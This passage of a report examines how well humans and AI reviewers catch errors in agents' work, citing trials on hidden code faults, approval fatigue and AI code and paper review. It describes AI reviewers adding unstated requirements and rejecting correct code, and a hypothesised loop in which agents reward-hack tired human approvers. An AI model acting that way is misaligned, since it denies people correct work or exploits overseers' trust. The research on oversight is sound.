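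METR also recorded the developers' screens. When they could use AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and going through its output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took about 9% of their time. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. Without those 11 minutes, it would still have taken 108, so checking explained only part of the slowdown in this trial.

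These developers used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's. METR began a larger trial that August and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. The uncertainty range for each estimate included a small slowdown.

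METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, which would remove the tasks where AI helped most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took. If a developer starts an agent on one task, reviews another and comes back an hour later, the recorded time is an hour, even though the task took perhaps ten minutes of attention. Anthropic's 80% figure has the same problem.

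The trial measured how quickly developers finished tasks, so it doesn't show how long their work waited for a colleague's approval. A team whose developers work 18% faster could still release software no sooner if its reviewers were already busy.

### Security flaws that people find faster than they fix

Agents have created a large backlog in security. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

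A count like this can make the backlog look worse than it is, because some of the reports were probably recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. The count also doesn't show which steps take the most time. For each report, a maintainer has to confirm that the flaw exists, decide how urgent it is, write a repair, make sure the repair breaks nothing else and release it. If the report includes a working attack, confirming the flaw may take minutes. Most of the remaining work is then repairing flaws and deciding which to fix first, so verifying reports faster wouldn't clear the backlog.

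Poor reports make verification itself a burden. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, his post on the decision, says that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 were real, down from more than 15% in earlier years. If each report takes an hour to assess, finding one real flaw now takes a maintainer more than 20 hours instead of fewer than seven. The reward was part of the problem because it encouraged people to submit AI-written reports without checking them, since a wrong report wasted the maintainers' time rather than their own.

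Agents can also write the repairs, which would help with a backlog like the one in Anthropic's ledger. But maintainers who want to read each repair before releasing it would still have thousands to read. Many are volunteers, so they can't hire more reviewers as easily as a company could.

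## Whether human reviewers catch errors and improve the work

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation. But if a maintainer reads every software repair before releasing it and still misses most faults, the review delays the release without making the software much safer.

### Faults that pass the tests

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a planted fault in two. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

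Participants repaired the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got towards a check like that:

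| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more faults without a targeted check. Nearly all of them did some checking, but much of it was too general to help, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. Five times, participants misread evidence that was on the screen.

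Beginner programmers repaired 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

People also miss errors made by agents that use a web browser. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people and an agent tried to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said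 that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Each study had only 12 participants, so the test of the display could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

Some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also take a shortcut by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Reviewers who assume this could miss the hidden faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

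### Approval fatigue

Many agents also ask for permission before actions such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when a coding agent asks for permission to run them. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw the text of one permission request change to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so fatigue made testers worse, but most approved the command even when fresh.

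The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the same agent proposes, so they don't approve everything out of habit. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and users usually know what they want from them. Some plans will be rejected because users changed their minds, not because the agent made an error.

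### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. When a machine takes over routine work, the operator's job is to watch it and step in when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, and they struggle to keep watching a machine that almost never goes wrong. A more reliable machine therefore leaves its operator less prepared for the rare emergency.

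Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone supervising an agent has to judge each request as an expert would, while keeping track of a long plan and more text than anyone can read, so people take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Their skills also fade from lack of practice, as in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model.

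They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce more of it, a form of reward hacking with a person as the verifier that makes careful review even harder.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's experiment directly measured the loss of attention within a session. The best measurement of skill loss that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from a study of doctors in Poland who used an AI system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Before they had the system, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients. Afterwards, they found growths in 22% when they worked without it. The study compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The system was also a visual aid, not an agent. Another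 study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but it didn't test whether those people had become worse at catching errors.

Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with coding agents and how many hidden faults they repaired. This is weak evidence against rapid skill loss, because a study of 36 people who reported their own experience could easily miss a moderate effect. The feedback loop therefore remains a hypothesis. A better test would follow the same reviewers for a year or more and measure how well they work without the agent.

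One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. But participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did adapt. After three tasks they saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of hidden faults they repaired then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but chose better checks. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from learning that the tasks contained traps.

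At work, reviewers may never hear about the errors they missed. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest planting known errors in agents' output to test reviewers, as airports do by adding images of weapons to baggage scans. They also recommend that reviewers take breaks, practice regularly without AI, and write down their own view before seeing the agent's.

Seeing a failure may make people more careful only briefly. When a task with a hidden fault came right after one with a visible failure, participants repaired 12 of 24 faults. When a correct task came in between, they repaired one of 11, though only six people were in that group.

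### Editing the work of a stronger model

Reviewers also change work, sometimes for the worse. The clearest evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a Yale trial that randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI. Their tasks, such as evaluating a supplier's contract or interpreting a statistical test, took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

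For analytical and writing tasks, Merali also had the models' unedited answers graded:

| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| People using weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0–6.0 |
| People using the strongest models | about 4.3 |

A model trained with ten times as much computing power scored about half a point higher on its own, but people who used it did no better than people who used the weaker model. People improved the weaker models' work by up to a point and lowered the grade of the strongest models' work by about a point. Newer models still made people faster, by about 8% for each year of progress.

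The bonus may explain part of this, because participants earned nothing extra for a 6 or a 7. It doesn't explain an average below 5, since submitting the strongest models' answers unchanged would usually have earned the bonus. But many participants may never have seen such an answer. They worked through a chat window, wrote their own prompts and could use the model as little as they liked. The trial therefore measured how well people work with a chatbot, and they might do better reviewing finished work. The tasks were also short, and the models had few of the tools agents use.

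The comparison uses 167 graded pieces of work from people with AI and 109 from models alone. Given the uncertainty, grades for people with AI could rise by up to about 0.3 points with each tenfold increase in computing, still well below the half-point rise for models alone.

People don't always reduce the benefit of a stronger model. In an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), a tenfold increase in model compute raised the grades of the translators' work by 0.18 standard deviations. Translators can compare each sentence with the original, which may make it easier to recognise a good translation and leave it alone.

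*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content.

A simple calculation shows why the same reviewer can help a weak agent and harm a strong one. If an agent gets a share *p* of its work wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors but spoils a share *h* of the correct work, the error rate after review is

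*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

Suppose the reviewer corrects 40% of errors, about the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and spoils 3% of correct work:

| Agent's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 30% | 20.1% |
| 10% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 4.1% |

Once the agent's error rate falls below about 7%, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors removed are much more serious than those added. A reviewer who can only send work back, without editing it, can't add errors directly, but rejecting good work wastes time.

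### Doctors working with AI

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little from GPT-4. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

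*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined the chat logs of two trials and found that physicians who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who typed short queries, so leaving out facts is probably not the explanation.

Newer trials have had better results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians chose treatments and tests. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

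*From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured method with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if the AI gave its opinion first and 82% if it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that used the AI. The method closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues' trial found between physicians using AI and the AI alone, but there is still no sign that clinicians improved on the AI's answers.

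Reviewers are much less accurate when the AI is wrong, which these averages don't show. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists read scans with an AI system's suggestions. Novices were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For experts, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. This over-reliance is the automation bias that overseers must watch for under the EU's AI Act. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. The paper also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, so human review is weakest where an independent check would be most useful.

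### Judging research ideas before anyone tries them

Sometimes a reviewer can be expert, careful and independent and still be unable to tell whether the work is good. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, studied this with research ideas about language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated written proposals by researchers and by an AI system, without knowing which were which, and had preferred the AI's. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying each one out and writing a short paper. Other experts rated the results from 1 to 10:

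| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended up slightly behind the human ideas, though with 43 projects the final difference could be due to chance. On most measures, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

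The researchers who carried out the ideas made some changes. To save money, they used automatic scoring in place of the human evaluation that six AI proposals had called for, but leaving those six out didn't alter the conclusion. It mattered more that reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, cost too much to run or lacked a fair comparison.

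The study covered only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a system built on a 2024 model. The final scores were also expert opinions, although by then the experts had experiments to judge. The study is still strong evidence that a quick expert rating can be a poor substitute for trying an idea. If an agent proposes a thousand ideas, hiring more experts to read them may not identify the good ones.

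### When human review helps

Human review is most useful when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, or at least makes different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. For this to work, people have to form their own opinion, which can take as long as doing the task. Spending that time makes sense for a difficult diagnosis, but on a routine contract it would remove most of the time saved by using an agent.

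The people who benefit most from AI advice are often the least able to tell when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of 28 physicians, AI suggestions helped the less experienced ones catch up with specialists in blood diseases, but biased suggestions reduced those gains.

Reviewers also do better with a small number of well-chosen cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases to reach 76% reliability, but only 29.6% of the second's. The second system was presumably better at identifying the cases it would get wrong. A company choosing an agent should therefore consider both how often it is right and how well it flags doubtful work.

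Reviewers also need to see the evidence. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily noticed faults when they saw a test fail. Explanations are less dependable. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, neither a standard AI answer nor a list of possible diagnoses reliably made physicians more accurate than no advice, and the format of the advice had a large effect. For the code that ignored refunds, a test showing that a refunded customer still owed money would help a reviewer more than a paragraph about how the code works.

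Finally, reviewers need time. Participants who repaired a hidden fault took almost 11 minutes on one short function. At that rate, a pull request with 30 functions would take about five and a half hours. Few teams can spend that long on every change, so it makes sense to reserve close reading for the riskiest ones, as Osmani does.

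## Whether AI systems can review the work of other AI systems

AI reviewers could do much of the reviewing that people have no time for. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 1,000 pull requests. The best agent took about ten minutes and cost about $3 per pull request. At that price, a team could have every change reviewed several times. Whether the team could do without human reviewers depends on how many faults the AI misses, how many false alarms it raises, and whether a second AI reviewer would find the faults the first one missed.

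### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a single language model that reads the task and the finished work and returns a verdict, often using a rubric. Developers can also ask several models, or the same model several times, and combine the answers. The Automated Reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) writes five reviews of a research paper, then makes a final decision based on all five, as a conference chair would.

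An AI reviewer can also be an agent with tools. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product that has several agents review a pull request at once, rechecks suspected bugs to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. Tools are useful because running a program produces evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one agent proved that a file was missing from a program's release package by installing the build tools and running a test build. But reading and searching made up 75% of the agents' steps, and running code only 8%.

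### What a second model adds

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) is the clearest test of whether review improves an answer. One model, the generator, answers a question. Another model, the reviewer, reads the question and the full answer, keeps the answer if it seems right and otherwise corrects it. The researchers formed 48 pairs from 12 models and tested each pair both with the stronger model as reviewer and with the weaker one. The 6,733 questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning, and a program graded every answer.

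Most studies report the gain over the generator, which is the accuracy after review minus the generator's accuracy alone. Zhang and Shrestha also calculated the gain over the stronger model, which is the accuracy after review minus what the better of the two models achieves alone. When the stronger model is the reviewer,

gain over the generator = gap between the models + gain over the stronger model

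In mathematics, the model Qwen3-8B is 39.6 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose Llama solves 400 problems out of 1,000:

| Who answers | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 400 |
| Llama, with Qwen reviewing | 732 |
| Qwen alone | 796 |

Review raises Llama's accuracy by 33.2 points, but the result is still 6.4 points below what Qwen achieves alone, so anyone with access to Qwen would get better results by asking it directly. The gain mostly reflects how much better Qwen is than Llama at mathematics.

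The same thing happened in most pairs:

| | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 48 | 48 |
| Review beat the generator | 42 | 8 |
| Review beat the stronger model | 1 | 8 |
| Average gain over the stronger model | −3.1 points | −1.6 points |

Review failed because reviewers tended to follow the answer they had read. One problem asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen got 11 when it worked alone, but as a reviewer it copied Llama's short list and answered 10. On all the questions that the reviewer could solve alone but the other model could not, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 17% when the weaker one did. When reviewers saw their own earlier correct answers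 to these questions instead of the other model's answers, they kept more than 90% of them.

Having both models answer separately and then choosing between their answers worked better than review. A simple statistical selector scored 1.2 points above the stronger model at 1.9 times its cost, while review scored lower than the selector at 2.6 to 2.8 times the stronger model's cost. But the selector had learned when to trust each model from questions with known answers. A version without that information, which picked the more confident model's answer, scored 3.7 points below the stronger model.

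These were fairly small open models without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the best current systems. The study cites one comparison with more capable systems, in which a review by Anthropic's Claude raised the score of OpenAI's Codex on coding tasks from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude alone scored 91.4%. The study also measures corrected answers, while a company often wants only a warning that something is wrong. A reviewer that adopts the generator's wrong answer would not give that warning.

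### Why two AI reviewers can miss the same fault

A second reviewer helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, and not at all if they are identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *p*, it becomes

share that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

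where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. With a miss rate of 10%:

| Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10% |

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same true and false statements and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 for models from different families.

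Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend using reviewers from different model families to reduce shared errors. Judging by the table, this helps only a little, and the benefit was even less clear in the experiment. Two models from the same family both accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. When the verdicts were read another way, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families was slightly worse. Better reviewers would help more. If each reviewer's miss rate fell from 10% to 5%, only 2% of faults would get past both, even at a correlation of 0.36.

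Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *φ* is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so not every departure from the majority view was a real mistake.

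Other tests also found that models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found problems that all 67 models in a test got wrong, so no vote among their answers could be right. Such problems made up 5.2% of a mathematics test and, in smaller experiments, 7.9% of coding problems and 12.7% of science questions without multiple-choice options.

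*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Two accurate reviewers can still miss fewer faults together than two less accurate ones, because each makes fewer mistakes. For example, if two reviewers each miss 5% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both would miss the same 3.1% of faults, compared with 4.2% for a less accurate pair with a correlation of 0.36.

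Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If a model agrees that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater, one of those answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues give an example in which two models judge 100 such pairs of statements and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true statement, so the contradiction is visible. In the other four, they reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Models that have learned to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, so this method finds few of their errors.

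### How many bugs AI code review finds

Good data exists on AI code reviewers because software projects record bugs that people later confirmed and fixed. Researchers can give an AI reviewer the pull request that introduced a bug and see whether it finds the bug. Yang and colleagues did this for 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 bugs from 11 projects. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) instead tested whether AI reviewers raise the same issues as human reviewers.

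| Test | Share found |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, best agent | 71.9% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, several agents | about 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues, best systems | about 33% |
| Pereira and colleagues, Google's Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% |

The highest figure comes from a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which could search the whole project. Pereira and colleagues used older models that either wrote a review in one step or wrote one and then revised it. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months before Opus 5, found only 47.7% of the bugs, so the rate rose by half between the two models.

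Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' test before the change was merged, and had missed the other half. The best agent listed 79.6% of the caught bugs and 64.2% of the missed ones among its top five comments. The paper also reports that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and people and the agent together catch 82.1%, but these figures follow from how the researchers chose the bugs. People caught all of one half by definition, and adding 64.2% of the other half gives 82.1%. The test therefore can't show that the agent is a better reviewer than a person. Still, the agent would have found nearly two thirds of a set of real bugs that human review had let through, which is a strong reason to use one.

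The agents' results were up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from two large private codebases. In those projects, only 23% of bugs were visible in the proposed change, compared with 46% in the open-source ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, of the project or of how the program behaves when it runs. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers also said that AI reviewers can make wrong comments because they lack unwritten knowledge about the project.

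Agents reviewing code usually find the right place but often miss the bug. Across all models, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in 56.2%. Sometimes the author's description misled them. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request text both described the code's intended behavior. This is a particular concern when reviewing agents' work, which often comes with a fluent and confident description.

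### False alarms

A reviewer that objects to everything would catch every bug, so the rate of false alarms also matters. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict. The rate rose to 14.0% when they also had to explain the verdict, and to 16.0% under the fullest prompt. Explanations help a person check an objection, but asking for them also led to more false objections. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists typical reasons for rejecting correct code. Models add requirements that nobody stated, predict crashes that can't happen, or treat a slow but correct program as a failure.

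Anthropic reports a much lower error rate for its own code review tool. According to InfoQ (2026), the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The tool checks each suspected bug a second time, which probably reduces errors. But the figure leaves out any wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking, and Anthropic sells the tool. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's is a share of findings and the earlier one is a share of correct programs.

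To see what such rates mean for a team, suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and that an AI reviewer objects to 72% of the faulty changes and 10.6% of the correct ones:

| | Faulty changes | Correct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 72 | 95 |
| Reviewer approves | 28 | 805 |

More than half of the AI's objections are false alarms, but if people review only the changes it objected to, they review 167 instead of 1,000. Of the changes the AI approved, 3.4% are faulty, compared with 10% of all changes. That may be good enough for an internal dashboard, but it would not be for a payment system. The 28 missed faults may also include the ones that are hardest for people to notice.

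A team also can't judge an AI reviewer by whether its comments sound sensible. Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but that it caught only 8.1% of the known bugs.

### Reviewing scientific papers

Research papers are harder to review because often no later bug report settles who was right. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and others from AI agents built on three models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was and whether the evidence supported it.

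| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were correct less often than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, by 6 to 10 percentage points, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top-rated human reviewers, and the other two models scored about the same as them.

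The comparison is uneven because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which encouraged them to leave out minor points, while people could write as many as they liked. The top-rated humans made about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did. The ratings of significance are also less certain than those of correctness, since two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time.

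Some of the AI reviewers' mistakes are easy to detect. One agent complained that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias, but an author could answer by pointing to the equation in the paper that corrected it. Detecting other mistakes requires knowledge of the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that, as a specialist explained, the laboratory CERN normally keeps internal. However, the agents read the code submitted with the papers, which one scientist admitted rarely having time to do.

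The AI reviewers also repeated one another. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Human reviews are about twice as long, which lowers their percentage, but the AI reviewers still overlapped roughly three times as much after adjusting for length. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would therefore reduce the variety of criticisms only slightly, while replacing all three would reduce it a lot. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the things that the human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

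An editor also needs a decision on whether to accept a paper. Yamada and colleagues compared their Automated Reviewer with the decisions of a large machine learning conference, ICLR. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, was 66% for papers from 2025. Human reviewers scored the same in an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS. But their errors were very different. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and should accept 320. At these error rates:

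| | Accepts out of the 320 | Accepts out of the other 680 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 266 | 354 |
| Human reviewers | 154 | 116 |

The Automated Reviewer would accept more weak papers than good ones. It might help identify papers that are unlikely to succeed, since only 54 of the 380 it rejects are good, but its approval is weak evidence that a paper is good. These figures also rely on a committee's decisions being correct, but in two NeurIPS experiments that Kim and colleagues cite, a second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

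Yamada and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to measure how good AI-written papers are, and it gave higher scores to papers by newer models. They also submitted three AI-written papers to human reviewers at a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent experiment on AI in peer review, run at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Some human reviewers and papers were randomly assigned to one of two rules. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging the work. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews were about 5 to 7% longer where the rules allowed some AI. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had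 used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of reviewers under the other rule said they had used one in a way it forbade. The result suggests that limited AI assistance doesn't change decisions much, but the experiment didn't test whether an AI could make those decisions itself.

### Work that AI reviewers can take over

AI reviewers are most useful for finding faults that somebody can then confirm, such as a crash, a gap in a proof or a number that differs between two tables. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) cites trials at two 2026 conferences that gave authors AI feedback on their papers. Among theory authors, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. People can already leave this search to AI, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a real find may save far more time.

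Approval is harder to delegate to an AI reviewer, because its finding nothing wrong is usually no evidence that the work is right. Yang and colleagues think the present results support approval without human review only for small changes with minor consequences. An AI reviewer could probably also approve routine documents on its own if mistakes are easy to reverse. It would have more difficulty with a large change to a private codebase, because whether the change is right may depend on information that isn't in the files. Only an experiment can show the value of a research idea or the effect of a drug.

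Companies also need ground truth to measure how accurate their AI reviewer is. Without it, nobody in the example of the 1,000 changes would know that 28 of the 833 approved changes were faulty. People could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the approvals, but they would need a new sample whenever the reviewer or the agent changed. They would also need to run the code, since a person who only reads it may miss the same faults as the AI.

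## What a computer can verify completely: proofs, specified programs and scored designs

For some kinds of work, a computer can supply the ground truth. If a sound proof checker accepts a mathematical proof, the proof is correct, and nobody has to check a sample of its results to estimate an error rate. A computer can be almost as conclusive when a program has an exact specification, or when a short calculation can measure a design's quality. But people still have to make sure that the statement being proved, the specification or the score captures what they want.

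### How a proof checker works

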